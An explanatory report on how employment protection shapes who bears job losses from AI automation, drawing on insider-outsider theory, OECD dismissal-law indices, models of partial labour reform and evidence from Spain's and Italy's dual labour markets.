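# Insiders, Outsiders and AI: Who Bears Automation When Incumbents Are Protected

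## Who are the insiders and outsiders, and what protects the insiders?

Labour economists call workers insiders if their jobs are costly for the employer to end or give to someone else, which may be because of law, a union agreement, a licence or experience. Outsiders lack that protection. They include people who are unemployed, new to work, on temporary contracts, freelance, or without the licence that an occupation requires. Economists developed the distinction in the 1980s to explain why unemployed people who would work for less did not displace those already in jobs. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because software that drafts letters and checks claims can do part of the work of both groups, but employers can let outsiders go more easily.

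Suppose two people process claims in the same insurance office. They do identical work, and an AI system can now do about half of it. One has held the job for fifteen years and has an open-ended contract. The other is four months into a six-month fixed-term contract. The manager decides the office needs one fewer claims handler.

To part with the second worker, the manager only has to wait two months for the contract to end. In virtually all countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, an employer can let a fixed-term contract lapse on its end date for any reason, with few or no restrictions, as Georgieff (2026) reports in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*. The rules on ending such a contract early are usually at least as strict as those for permanent staff, so the manager has good reason to wait. To dismiss the fifteen-year veteran, the manager must give notice,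 pay severance and have a reason that would stand up in court. The averages below, in months of pay, are calculated from the four-year figures and the ratios that Georgieff gives for 36 countries.

| Time in an open-ended job | Notice | Severance pay |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 years | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 2.7 | 3.7 |

At fifteen years' tenure, the bill falls between the last two rows. That is not prohibitive for a post that costs a full salary every year. But the averages cover a wide range, from nothing in the United States to six months' pay in Türkiye at four years' tenure. Such pay is also only part of the restructuring cost, which is everything an employer bears to remove a post, including delay and legal risk. In Italy, for example, an employer that loses an unfair-dismissal case against a permanent worker owes 6 to 36 months' pay.

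The arithmetic is the same whichever of the two is better at the job. The manager may also keep both and shrink the office by attrition (not replacing people who leave). The person who loses out is then a would-be applicant, who never learns of the job.

Few workers are fully insiders or fully outsiders. In *Insiders versus Outsiders*, a survey of the theory they founded, Lindbeck and Snower (2000) treat insider status as something workers gain gradually with time in the job. They apply the terms to many pairs of groups, including employed and unemployed, senior and junior, and permanent and temporary workers.

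### Four sources of protection

Dismissal law is the most visible source of insiders' protection. Employment protection covers the legal rules and costs of dismissing workers, individually or in groups. Governments impose these rules to prevent arbitrary firing and to make employers bear part of a dismissal's cost to others, such as unemployment benefits and lost taxes. Most countries have stricter rules for cutting many jobs at once, as a firm might when it automates a whole department. Employers must then wait an average of 30 days before giving notice, compared with 9 days for a single dismissal on economic grounds.

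These rules help workers. Georgieff cites Swedish research in which longer notice led to less time out of work and higher pay afterwards, and in which people searched more effectively during notice than once unemployed. TUAC's *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026), a brief from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, cites Francesconi and Sonedda's study of Italy's 2012 reform. After the reform weakened protection, workers were less likely to be re-hired and earned less when they were, and the young were among those hit hardest. TUAC advocates for unions, but the finding counts against the assumption that weaker protection automatically helps outsiders. However, Georgieff also cites industry-level studies that link strict dismissal rules to less technology adoption, and others in which employers respond to strict rules by hiring on temporary contracts instead.

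Collective agreements are a second source of protection, and unions can use them to win protections that the law doesn't provide. *Ports and Ladders* (Osterman and Burton, 2005), a review of research on careers inside firms, describes American workplaces of the early twentieth century in which foremen ruled largely as they pleased. Unions wanted predictable rules, so they bargained for seniority rights and for limits on which tasks each job included. Some non-union firms copied these rules to keep unions out. A seniority rule on layoffs determines who leaves first, but it doesn't stop an employer from cutting posts. Under the strictest version, last-in-first-out, the most recent hire goes first. Some countries also write this version into statute.

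An occupational licence is legal permission required to do certain work for pay, and its scope of practice is the list of tasks reserved for licence holders. It protects a task rather than a worker's contract, so a clinic can dismiss a doctor and still need another doctor to sign prescriptions. In a March 2026 study of its own usage data, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, found no use of Claude to authorise drug refills, although earlier researchers had judged that a language model could at least double the speed of that task. Anthropic lists legal constraints among the general reasons for such gaps, but does not show that they explain this one.

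Experience protects employees even where no rule does. A firm that replaces an employee pays to advertise, screen and train, and the newcomer needs time to become useful. Lindbeck and Snower add that established workers can refuse to cooperate with newcomers who undercut them, or harass them, which reduces the firm's savings from hiring cheaper replacements. Neither cost requires a union or a statute, so they expect both in the United States as well. These sources of protection are hard to measure separately. Lindbeck (2011), in *Comments on Skedinger*, warns that legal protection may either substitute for the other costs of replacing workers or reinforce them. An AI tool that captured most of what a fifteen-year veteran knows would make the veteran easier to replace but would not change the severance the firm owes.

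The sources of protection are separate, so one person can be an insider by one and an outsider by another. An agency nurse has a licence but no secure post. An American engineer who is the only one who understands an old billing system may be almost irreplaceable yet have no legal claim to severance. Under the British rules in force in January 2025, an employer could dismiss someone nine months into an open-ended job for any reason the law did not expressly forbid, so that employee had no more protection than a colleague whose fixed-term contract was running out.

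### Internal labour markets and ports of entry

The idea that security belongs to jobs as well as to the people in them comes largely from American research of the late 1960s. In *Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis* (1971), Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore drew on six years of labour market studies that reflected that decade's policy concerns, including automation. Their central concept is the internal labour market, an administrative unit, such as a factory, in which rules rather than supply and demand set pay and assign jobs. Outsiders can join only at certain grades, called "ports of entry", which in manufacturing tend to be at the bottom. The firm fills the jobs above by promotion or transfer, so outsiders cannot compete for them. Doeringer and Piore contrast this with migrant labour in California, where hardly any such rules exist.

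*Notes for a Theory of Labor Market Stratification* (Piore, 1972) extends this work to the whole economy. It describes a primary sector with good pay, due process, prospects for advancement and above all stable employment, and a secondary sector with low pay, harsh or capricious supervision and constant turnover. Economists call a labour market dual when its jobs split into well-protected and weakly protected ones and few people move from the second kind to the first. The restricted movement matters as much as the split, because a temporary job that turns permanent after a year is a kind of apprenticeship. In Piore's secondary sector, by contrast, two workers who change jobs may simply end up in each other's old ones.

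It is less certain how well this fits office work, where generative AI is most capable. Doeringer and Piore thought that clerical jobs resembled factory jobs in their entry points and promotion lines, but a year later Piore listed clerical work among the types that his scheme did not easily cover. Osterman and Burton describe a study by Baker, Gibbs and Holmstrom of a bank's personnel records from the 1980s, which found clear job ladders and pay sheltered from the outside market but no well-defined ports of entry. That study covered only one bank, and Doeringer and Piore themselves conceded that they lacked the data to test quantitatively how rigid the rules were.

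The port of entry is probably the most useful idea in this literature for thinking about AI. If software can do the tasks of the lowest grade, a firm can stop hiring into that grade without dismissing anyone.

The United States has a dual labour market despite having little dismissal law. Ahn, Hobijn and Şahin (2023), in *The Dual U.S. Labor Market Uncovered*, sorted Americans by their patterns of movement into and out of work between 1980 and 2021. About 55 percent of the population belong to a primary segment whose members almost always have jobs. A secondary segment of 14 percent accounts for most of the labour market's short-run fluctuations. If AI harms temporary workers in Spain more than permanent ones, some of that difference might have arisen even under American law.

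### How the OECD scores dismissal law

Anyone comparing countries has to turn all this law into a number, and governments and researchers commonly use the OECD's index. Its staff read statutes, collective agreements and case law, with help from national officials and experts, as the OECD explains. They score each country from 0, the least restrictive, to 6. For individual dismissals four categories count equally:

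- the procedure before an employer can give notice
- notice and severance pay, each at nine months, four years and twenty years in the job
- the definition of unfair dismissal and the remedies that courts impose
- enforcement, which includes the time limit for a claim and the burden of proof

Collective dismissals have their own score. The overall index for open-ended contracts gives a weight of 5/7 to the score for individual dismissals and 2/7 to the score for collective ones, so a country with 3.0 on the first and 3.7 on the second scores 3.2 overall. A separate index for temporary contracts gives equal weight to the rules on hiring for a fixed term, hiring through agencies, and ending a fixed-term contract.

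The index measures formal rules. It leaves out access to labour courts and the length of proceedings, though Georgieff acknowledges that both influence firms' decisions to dismiss workers. The United States has some of the least stringent rules overall but scores high in the enforcement category, because workers can have a long time to file a claim. The index also doesn't measure compliance. Spain already had fairly strict limits on temporary contracts before its 2022 reform, yet 24 to 27 percent of its employees were on such contracts from 2015 to 2021. Licences and hard-to-replace experience are not part of the index either.

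The UK government's *Assessing the legal and economic implications of the Employment Rights Act 2025* relies on a different measure, a labour regulation index from Cambridge. National scores of either kind are best read as rough rankings of countries, and are a poor guide to what a particular employer would pay to dismiss a particular claims handler.

### Exposure, adoption and the before-and-after comparison

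AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, while AI adoption is actual use by a firm or worker. A common exposure score, from Eloundou and colleagues, gives a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. On that scale, Anthropic puts office and administrative work at 90 percent and computer and mathematical work at 94 percent, but actual use of Claude covered only 33 percent of the tasks in the computer and mathematical group.

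*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses AI agent configurations from the code-sharing site GitHub. It distinguishes a middle layer, called observed exposure, in which there is evidence that people use AI for a task but not that it has become part of how they work. Its main finding, which bears directly on insiders, is that the occupations best placed to automate their own work are not the ones doing so. The paper infers that something other than technical feasibility governs adoption at the top of the labour market. GitHub users are not representative of the workforce, so this evidence is only suggestive.

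Representative surveys also show a gap between exposure and use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them from the first half of 2024. About 12 percent used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3 percent to about a quarter across countries. Exposure strongly predicted use, especially among university graduates and people whose jobs involve abstract work. These levels have surely risen since. In American surveys that Henseke cites, use at work rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026.

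To learn whether AI has cost anyone a job, many researchers compare workers in more and less exposed occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Suppose employment falls from 100 to 97 in the exposed occupations and grows from 100 to 104 in the others. The estimate is −7, which is a relative employment decline, a fall measured against a comparison group. Only three of those seven jobs disappeared. The other four would have been added if the exposed occupations had grown like the rest.

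The comparison depends on the assumption that, without AI, the two groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers test this by looking for diverging trends before the cut-off date. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) does so, and also repeats the analysis on the same workers with only the exposure score changed, to see how much the answer depends on the choice of score. Parallel trends before the cut-off don't guarantee that the groups would have stayed parallel afterwards. The choice of starting year also matters, because the pandemic raised unemployment far more among the less exposed, who more often work in person. The OECD adds that the gap between youth unemployment and everyone else's began to widen before large language models arrived, and that its current evidence does not show that AI is the cause.

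The method also misses harm that affects all occupations equally, because it cancels out in the subtraction. Anthropic estimates that its own comparison could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It also notes that young people who are not hired may leave the labour force without counting as unemployed, so a study of unemployment alone could easily miss young people being shut out of entry-level jobs.

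To study the role of protection, researchers also need to test whether the gap between exposed and less exposed workers widens more under strict dismissal rules than under lenient ones. Countries differ in far more than their dismissal law, so comparisons within a country are more convincing where they exist. Italy, for instance, applies stricter rules to firms with more than 15 employees, so researchers can compare firms above and below that threshold.

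### Speed and incidence

In the insurance office, protection raises two easily confused questions. The first is whether the veteran's contract leads the insurer to introduce the AI system later or use less of it, which requires data on adoption. The second is who loses work, or the chance of getting it, for a given amount of automation. Answering this requires employment and hiring records by age, contract and licence.

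Whether protection slows AI adoption and who bears the losses are separate questions. An insurer that can save enough by letting temporary contracts lapse and leaving vacancies unfilled may adopt AI as quickly as it would have without protection. Protection then shifts the losses to people with weaker contracts or no job yet. An insurer that cannot save enough that way may put off the purchase until the veteran retires, in which case the temporary worker may also keep a job for a few more years. A fall in youth hiring in a country with strict protection therefore would not show that protection had slowed adoption, and even if adoption there were fast, protection could still have changed who lost work.

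## How does protection change what an employer does when AI can take over some of the work?

Protection makes workers expensive to remove and can also raise what an employer pays to keep them. Both effects matter when an employer compares the price of AI with the price of the work it would replace.

### Why insiders can earn more than outsiders would accept

Suppose an equally capable outsider would handle claims for 34,000 euros a year, and replacing an established clerk would cost the insurer the equivalent of another 6,000 a year in severance, recruitment and training. The clerk can then demand up to 40,000 euros, because the insurer would lose money by replacing a clerk who earns less than that. This is the core of Lindbeck and Snower's theory. Competition from outsiders would push the clerk's pay down to 34,000 euros if replacement cost nothing, and would have no effect on it if the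 cost were prohibitive.

Bertola argued in 1990 that an employer could in principle recover the premium by underpaying newcomers, who will later be insiders themselves. Total labour costs would then stay the same, and so would hiring. Lindbeck and Snower reply that the discount would often have to be so large that newcomers would be paying for their jobs. Most could not borrow the money, and minimum wages rule out such low pay. Newcomers would also fear that the firm might take the discount and then dismiss them before they gained protection. Insiders also have reason to resist cheap newcomers, who could replace them.

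So a new hire costs the firm more over their career, and the firm hires fewer people. Lindbeck and Snower consider this wage effect unambiguous and possibly large. They are less sure about the direct effect of turnover costs, which discourage hiring in good times and dismissals in bad times.

AI probably weakens insiders who rely on experience and solidarity more than those who rely on dismissal law. When an employer replaces a clerk with software, there is no newcomer to train or for colleagues to shun.

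### What happens when only temporary contracts become easier to end

From the late 1970s, several European governments made it easier to hire on fixed-term contracts but left the rules for open-ended contracts unchanged because incumbents opposed broader change. In *The Perverse Effects of Partial Labor Market Reform*, Blanchard and Landier (2001) built a model to test their suspicion that this could leave young workers worse off.

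In the model, a firm hires every newcomer into an entry job and learns after about a year how productive the person is. It can then end the job at a low cost, c₀, or keep the worker in a regular job that carries a high firing cost, c. A worker who has c behind them can bargain for more pay, and the firm knows this when it decides. It therefore keeps a worker only if

joint gain from staying together ≥ c − c₀

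where the joint gain counts what both the firm and the worker would lose by parting. If the two costs are equal, the firm keeps everyone for whom staying is worthwhile. A reform that cuts c₀ and leaves c alone widens the gap, so the firm lets go of people it would have promoted and tries its luck with someone new.

Blanchard and Landier simulated a cut in the cost of firing a worker from an entry job, from six months of the job's output to two, while the cost for a regular job stayed at 24 months. Where workers differed little in productivity, the chance that an entry job ended in a lay-off rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected wait for a regular job rose from two years to nearly six, and output fell by almost 5 percent. Where workers differed a lot, the chance of a lay-off rose less, from 0.45 to 0.75, and workers were better off overall because entry jobs became easier to find. Partial reform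 can therefore help or harm outsiders even in this model, which is best known for showing the harm. From French data on people in their early twenties, Blanchard and Landier concluded that turnover had risen substantially, that unemployment had not become much shorter, and that young workers were, if anything, worse off.

Cahuc, Charlot and Malherbet (2012), in *Explaining the Spread of Temporary Jobs and its Impact on Labor Turnover*, explain temporary contracts by differences in how long work lasts. If dismissal is costly, firms use fixed-term contracts for work they expect to end soon. Trying people out does not explain the shortest contracts, because in France in the 2000s the average temporary job lasted about six weeks, while open-ended contracts already came with a trial period of at least two months. In the paper's calibrated model, stricter protection of open-ended jobs barely changes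 total employment, because temporary jobs replace most of the permanent ones that disappear, but output changes by about twenty times as much as employment.

This version may be more relevant to AI. A firm that expects software to take over a task within two years has a reason to staff that task now with workers on fixed-term contracts. AI would then affect outsiders before the software had replaced anyone.

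Partial reform of employment protection can raise employment temporarily, an effect that Boeri and Garibaldi (2005) call a honeymoon in *Two Tier Reforms of Employment Protection*. Suppose a firm wants 120 workers in good years and 80 in bad ones, good and bad years are equally common, and the firm can never dismiss anyone. In the simplest version of their model, it employs 100. If the law then allows temporary contracts, the firm keeps its 100 insiders and adds 20 temporary workers in good years, so average employment rises to 110. As insiders retire, the firm replaces them with temporary workers, until it can shrink to 80 in bad years and the average returns to 100. Italian firm data from 1995 to 2000 fit part of this account. A country some way past its honeymoon when AI arrives would have a large group of temporary workers whom employers could let go almost at once.

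The models differ on pay. Boeri (2010) predicts in a set of lecture slides, *Labour Market Segmentation*, that partial reform widens the pay gap between entry jobs and continuing ones. In Blanchard and Landier's simulations, pay in entry jobs rises for a given level of productivity, because workers accept low starting pay for the chance of a permanent job and want more when that chance falls.

Strict protection limits job losses, while easy temporary contracts add to them. Cahuc and Postel-Vinay (2001), in *Temporary Jobs, Employment Protection and Labor Market Performance*, find that combining the two can raise unemployment and reduce efficiency. In their model, a majority of workers may still prefer the combination when a few shareholders own the firms and workers receive none of the profits. If everyone shared equally in profits, most workers would prefer no firing costs at all.

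### A worked example: twenty surplus clerks

An invented firm has 100 clerks, each paid 40,000 euros a year. An AI system that costs 300,000 euros a year makes 20 of their posts unnecessary. Over four years, the system costs 1.2 million euros, and removing all 20 posts on the first day would save 3.2 million in pay. The firm's gain depends on how it can remove the posts.

| How the 20 posts go | Pay saved (€m) | Dismissal cost (€m) | AI cost (€m) | Four-year gain (€m) |
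|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fixed-term contracts end | 3.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Dismissal at half a year's pay each | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Attrition, five posts at the start of each year | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Dismissal at 2.6 years' pay each | 3.2 | 2.08 | 1.2 | −0.08 |

If the law makes dismissal cost s years of pay per clerk, the firm gains 2.0 − 0.8s million from dismissing clerks. It gains 0.8 million from attrition whatever s is. The two gains are equal when s is 1.5, so a firm that has to choose between them dismisses clerks when the cost is below 1.5 years of pay and freezes hiring to rely on attrition when it is above.

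In the average country covered by the OECD's figures, notice and severance together come to roughly half a year's pay after twenty years' service. The threshold of a year and a half applies to the whole restructuring cost, not just to these payments, so it is less extreme than the comparison suggests. When Blanchard and Landier wrote, French law set severance at about a tenth of a month's pay per year of service, but they thought a total firing cost of about a year and a half of average output was reasonable for France, counting the administrative and legal steps.

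The firm buys the AI system on the same day in all three profitable cases, but different people bear the loss. If it lets fixed-term contracts end, 20 temporary workers lose their jobs. If it dismisses insiders, 20 of them lose their jobs and receive compensation. If it freezes hiring, 20 vacancies never open over the four years, and no one receives compensation.

This result depends heavily on how many clerks leave each year.

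| Clerks leaving each year | Four-year gain from attrition (€m) | Dismissal cost at which the firm stops dismissing (years' pay) | What the firm does above that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 | 2.5 | Does without AI |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | Breaks even with or without AI |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Freezes hiring |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Freezes hiring |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Freezes hiring |

An office with high turnover hardly needs to dismiss anyone. Protection keeps AI out of this firm only if dismissal costs more than two and a half years' pay and fewer than three clerks leave each year. Even then, the result depends on the four-year horizon, because with two clerks leaving each year the system would pay for itself in the seventh year.

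A real firm could also combine dismissals with a hiring freeze. With dismissal at 2.6 years' pay and five leavers a year, dismissing five clerks on the first day would bring the last five cuts forward by three years. That saves 0.6 million in pay for 0.52 million in dismissal costs, so the total gain rises from 0.8 to 0.88 million. The general rule, from Boeri and Garibaldi's model, is that a firm dismisses a worker when the expected loss from keeping them, allowing for the chance that they leave anyway, exceeds the cost of dismissal, and otherwise waits. A firm that can combine the two methods therefore moves gradually from dismissals to a freeze as dismissal costs rise, instead of switching at a year and a half's pay, and relies on the freeze alone only when the cost reaches three years' pay.

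The example leaves out several things that could matter:

- **Discounting.** Firms pay for dismissals at once and save on wages later. At 5 percent a year, with pay due at the start of each year, the switching point falls slightly, from 1.5 to about 1.45 years' pay.
- **Growth.** If the workload grew by five posts a year, the firm could avoid ten hires a year instead of five, and the gain from a freeze would double to 1.6 million.
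- **Retraining.** If the firm had 20 vacancies elsewhere at the same pay, and could retrain each clerk for 10,000 euros, it would gain 1.8 million. That beats dismissal at half a year's pay, though it also closes those vacancies to outsiders.
- **Contract dates.** If the 20 fixed-term contracts had six months left to run, waiting for them to end would cost 0.4 million, the same as dismissing insiders at half a year's pay.
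- **Working hours.** Lindbeck and Snower expect firms with high turnover costs to adjust hours more and headcount less, so the clerks might all end up working shorter weeks.

The example also fixes pay at 40,000 euros whatever the level of protection, which the theory of insider wages gives good reason to doubt.

### Can protection encourage automation?

If clerks without protection all earned the 34,000 euros a year that the outsider would accept, replacing 20 of them with AI would gain the firm 1.52 million over four years, with no dismissal costs. With protection, clerks earn 40,000 and cost half a year's pay to dismiss, and the gain is 1.6 million. Protection makes the AI system slightly more attractive here because it raises the pay the firm saves by more than the cost of the dismissals. If dismissal cost a full year's pay, the gain would drop to 1.2 million and protection would discourage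 the firm from replacing the clerks.

Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2021), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, explain how strict employment law could either delay or encourage automation. It can delay automation by limiting the grounds on which a firm may cut staff. It also makes any investment riskier, because the firm is more exposed if business turns bad. But strict law also removes one of labour's main advantages over machines, since employers can normally hire and dismiss people more quickly than they can buy and sell equipment.

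Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2017), in *Technology and Labor Regulations*, argue that protection increases automation in low-skill work and reduces it in high-skill work. In their model, firms learn how capable workers are only after hiring them. Firing costs lead firms to keep more of the less capable workers, which makes each unit of useful work more expensive. This effect is strongest in low-skill work, so firms there replace more labour with machines. Because the two kinds of work compete in the wider economy, labour in high-skill work becomes relatively cheap, and firms there automate less.

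Their evidence on capital, productivity and patents in rich countries broadly fits, but they didn't have enough data on actual technologies to test the mechanism directly. The model also has two levels of skill, and it is unclear which one a claims clerk belongs to. If clerks count as low-skilled, strict protection should make employers buy AI for their work sooner. It should make employers slower to buy AI for the work of programmers or lawyers, though generative AI can do a good deal of that work too.

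Alesina and colleagues also give a reason to keep strict protection even if it distorts technology. In their numerical example, higher firing costs lower efficiency but raise average welfare, mainly because fewer people end up out of work on low benefits. The example uses only one set of assumed numbers, but a comparison based only on output would miss this welfare gain.

Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, starts from bargaining power. Economists speak of hold-up when one side makes an investment it can't undo, and the other side then uses this to demand a larger share of the returns. In Presidente's model a firm buys equipment first and negotiates pay afterwards, and the wage is

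w = β[R − K(1 − σ)]

where R is revenue, K is the cost of the equipment, β is the workers' bargaining power and σ is the share of K that the firm would lose if production stopped. Take R = 100, K = 60 and β = 0.5. If the firm could resell the equipment for its full cost, σ is 0, the wage is 20 and the firm keeps a profit of 20. If the equipment is worthless elsewhere, σ is 1 and the wage is 50. The firm then loses 10, so it would not have invested in the first place.

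A firm in that position can avoid the problem by using machines that need no workers. Presidente therefore expects strong labour institutions to increase investment in machines that replace people and reduce investment in machines that people operate. Using industry data from 35 OECD countries between 1993 and 2015, he finds that stronger institutions are associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 extra robots per 1,000 workers in industries where equipment is hard to resell. The pattern holds for constitutional labour rights, employee representation and union coverage, but not for union membership. He acknowledges that the link may not be causal. None of his four measures is a dismissal cost, so the result is better evidence about bargaining power than about severance.

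An AI assistant that is useless without a clerk resembles the equipment in Presidente's model, and powerful clerks could demand a share of the profit from it. An AI system that handles claims alone lets the firm bypass them. The hold-up problem should be milder in both cases if the firm rents the software and can cancel, though it can't recover the months it spent adapting the system to its files.

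Traverso and colleagues found signs of both deterrence and hold-up in 19 countries between 2006 and 2016. Strict dismissal law was associated with fewer robots overall, but the association was weaker in industries that already used a lot of capital, where workers can do more damage by stopping production. The two predictions may therefore be right in different industries.

### Job security and cooperation

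A firm that wants to automate claims handling usually needs help from its clerks, who know which cases don't fit the written rules and which of the software's answers look right but are wrong. A clerk who shares this knowledge may make their own job unnecessary. This is hold-up in the other direction, since the employer can dismiss the clerk and keep the returns on the clerk's effort.

Protection makes it harder for a firm to exploit its workers. According to Traverso and colleagues, Acharya and colleagues argue that workers commit themselves more to innovation when they have less reason to fear such exploitation. Traverso and colleagues also cite a study of European firms by Belloc and colleagues, which found that workplaces with employee representation used more automation. Belloc and colleagues take this to mean that representatives favour technology that works alongside staff and comes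 with better-designed jobs. Presidente mentions later work by the same group, which found that representation was associated with more robots, especially where workers and managers cooperated well. These studies concern innovation in general or older kinds of automation, so the argument would have to be tested separately for AI.

The clerks' help could be worth a lot to the firm. Suppose the AI system in the example makes 20 posts unnecessary if the clerks help, but only 10 if they don't. If the firm can dismiss clerks with half a year's pay, they keep their knowledge to themselves, and the firm gains 0.2 million over four years. If they trust the firm to shrink only by attrition, they help, and it gains 0.8 million over the same period. An employer could promise not to dismiss anyone, but the clerks would find that promise easier to believe if the law backed it.

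Insiders may not be so helpful, however. Lindbeck and Snower describe insiders who use their security to obstruct cheaper rivals, and insiders might well treat software the same way. Traverso and colleagues add that strict protection encourages firms and workers to invest heavily in existing methods, which makes switching to new ones more expensive. The cooperation argument also barely applies to temporary workers. A clerk whose contract ends in March has no added reason to train the software, and a firm that relies on such clerks may get less use from its AI system.

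### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts predict less entry-level hiring, so data on staff turnover, contract types and the kind of AI that firms buy are more useful for telling them apart.

| Account | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Dismissal costs deter adoption | Firms under strict dismissal law use less AI, above all where few people leave each year |
| Firms adjust through attrition and non-renewal | AI use is similar under strict and lenient law, but under strict law more of the cuts fall on new hires and temporary staff |
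| Partial reform (Blanchard and Landier; Cahuc and colleagues) | Where only open-ended jobs are costly to end, exposed occupations move towards short contracts and fewer temporary workers become permanent |
| Induced automation (Alesina and colleagues) | Strict protection goes with more automation of low-skill work and less of high-skill work |
| Hold-up (Presidente) | Where workers bargain from strength, firms buy more AI that replaces staff and less that assists them, especially if their other equipment is hard to resell |
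| Cooperation | Workers with secure jobs share more knowledge and use AI more readily than temporary colleagues in the same job, and their firms gain more from it |

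## What did Southern Europe's dual labour markets do to young and temporary workers?

Spain, Italy, Portugal and Greece have combined well-protected open-ended jobs with temporary ones that employers can end easily, though to a much lesser extent in Greece than in Spain. Since the 1980s these countries have had severe recessions and repeated changes in the law, and researchers have used both to find out who lost work and pay.

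### How temporary jobs became common

Almost all jobs in Franco's Spain were permanent. The Workers' Statute of 1980 kept most restrictions on dismissal (García Pérez, Marinescu and Vall Castello, 2014, *Can Fixed-Term Contracts Put Low Skilled Youth on a Better Career Path?*). Employers owed 20 days' pay per year of service for a fair dismissal and 45 days for an unfair one, and labour courts found most dismissals unfair. Firms could use temporary contracts only for temporary work, such as seasonal jobs.

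In 1984, after unemployment passed 20 percent, Spain's government let firms use temporary contracts of up to three years for any kind of work. A firm that ended one owed the worker 8 days' pay per year of service, or nothing in some cases, and the worker could not appeal. The rules for permanent jobs stayed the same. The share of employees on temporary contracts rose from about 10 percent in the 1980s to over 30 percent by the early 1990s. More than 95 percent of people hired between 1985 and 1994 started on a temporary contract, and firms turned only about a tenth of these contracts into permanent jobs.

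Italy took longer than Spain to loosen its limits on temporary hiring. Daruich, Di Addario and Saggio (2022), in *The effects of partial employment protection reforms*, describe a 1962 law that listed the cases in which a firm could hire temporarily, such as replacing someone on sick leave. A 1987 law allowed national sector agreements to add to the list, and a 1997 law introduced temporary work agencies. In 2001 a decree replaced the list with a general permission to hire temporarily for technical, production, organisational or substitution reasons. Like the Spanish law of 1984, the decree left the protection of permanent staff unchanged.

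Portugal sharply restricted dismissals after its 1974 revolution and allowed fixed-term contracts soon afterwards. On the OECD's overall index for 2003, it tied with Turkey for the strictest employment protection. Greece fits the pattern least well because it has relied more on self-employment than on temporary contracts, and after 2010 it cut notice and severance for permanent staff under its bailout programmes. In the early 2020s, roughly one in six employees in Portugal and one in ten in Greece had a temporary contract.

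The Spanish figures below come from *Does limiting temporary work improve employment stability?* (Felgueroso, García-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), and the Italian ones from *Employment*, a newspaper report in Il Sole 24 Ore on Eurostat data. "Young" means up to age 30 in the Spanish figures and 15 to 29 in the Italian ones.

| Country and year | All employees on temporary contracts (%) | Young employees on temporary contracts (%) |
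|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2007 | 32 | 51 |
| Spain, 2012 | 24 | 46 |
| Spain, 2021 | 26 | 53 |
| Spain, 2024 | 16 | 33 |
| Italy, 2019 | 17 | 48 |
| Italy, 2025 | 14 | 37 |

Young employees are still two to three times as likely as employees overall to be on a temporary contract. In Italy, the share of employees on temporary contracts is also higher among women than men, and it reaches 21 percent among non-EU citizens. The share can fall because temporary workers lose their jobs, which explains most of Spain's eight-point drop between 2007 and 2012.

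### Who lost work after 2008

Unemployment was about 8 percent in both Spain and France just before the financial crisis, then rose to 10 percent in France and 23 percent in Spain. *Two-Tier Labour Markets in the Great Recession* (Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues, 2012) estimates that Spain could have avoided about 45 percent of its increase by adopting French employment protection.

In both Spain and France, the job losses were concentrated among temporary workers. According to the working-paper version, Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues (2010), Spain had a net loss of 1.33 million jobs in the two years from the end of 2007. Temporary jobs fell by 1.38 million, so open-ended jobs grew slightly. France had a net loss of 277,000 jobs, with temporary jobs falling by 324,000. These net changes don't show that some permanent workers lost their jobs and some temporary workers were made permanent.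 The countries differed most in how many workers were exposed. Before the crisis, nearly a third of Spanish employees had temporary contracts, compared with about a seventh in France.

The OECD's index gave Spain an overall score of 3.1 and France 3.0, but the rules differed a good deal in practice. France allowed temporary contracts in only nine situations, while Spanish authorities hardly checked whether employers had a valid reason for using them. Spanish firms that went to court over a dismissal lost about three times in four, so they often admitted at once that a dismissal was unfair and paid the 45 days.

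Bentolila and colleagues estimated the effect of these differences by extending the kind of model Blanchard and Landier used. Their measure of the cost of ending a permanent job includes legal and administrative procedures but not ordinary severance pay, because workers receive it and may accept lower wages in return. That cost is 2 quarters' wages in Spain and 1.33 in France.

They fitted the model to each country in the 2005 to 2007 boom, then added a fall in productivity large enough to reproduce the recession. For Spain they also had to assume that matching unemployed people with vacancies became harder, since construction had collapsed and few Spaniards move between regions. In this simulation, Spanish unemployment rises by 7.4 percentage points under Spanish rules and by 4.1 under French rules.

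The 45 percent estimate assumes that firing costs and unemployment benefits stay tied to pre-crisis wages. If they fall along with wages instead, French rules prevent only about 20 percent of the increase. Bentolila and colleagues prefer the higher figure, partly because real wages in Spain rose during the slump. Even on that estimate, French rules would have made things worse at first, because firms could have dismissed permanent staff more cheaply, and would have helped only later, as firms hired more.

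### What happened to people who started on temporary contracts

Several European studies have found that a temporary job is often a stepping stone to a permanent one. Most of them compare people who took a temporary job with similar people who did not, a comparison that can favour temporary work even if the spread of such work does harm. A school-leaver may do better with a six-month contract than with no job, but might soon have found a permanent job in a country where firms had no easier option than permanent hiring.

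García-Pérez, Marinescu and Vall Castelló (2019) avoid this problem by comparing people who started work under different rules. They use social security records to follow Spanish-born men who had dropped out of high school and started work just before or just after the 1984 reform. The two groups should be much alike, so a sudden difference between them probably reflects the reform. They find that, in their first ten years, men who started under the new rules worked 4.9 percent fewer days and earned 9.8 percent less. Over 27 years, their yearly earnings were 7.3 percent lower.

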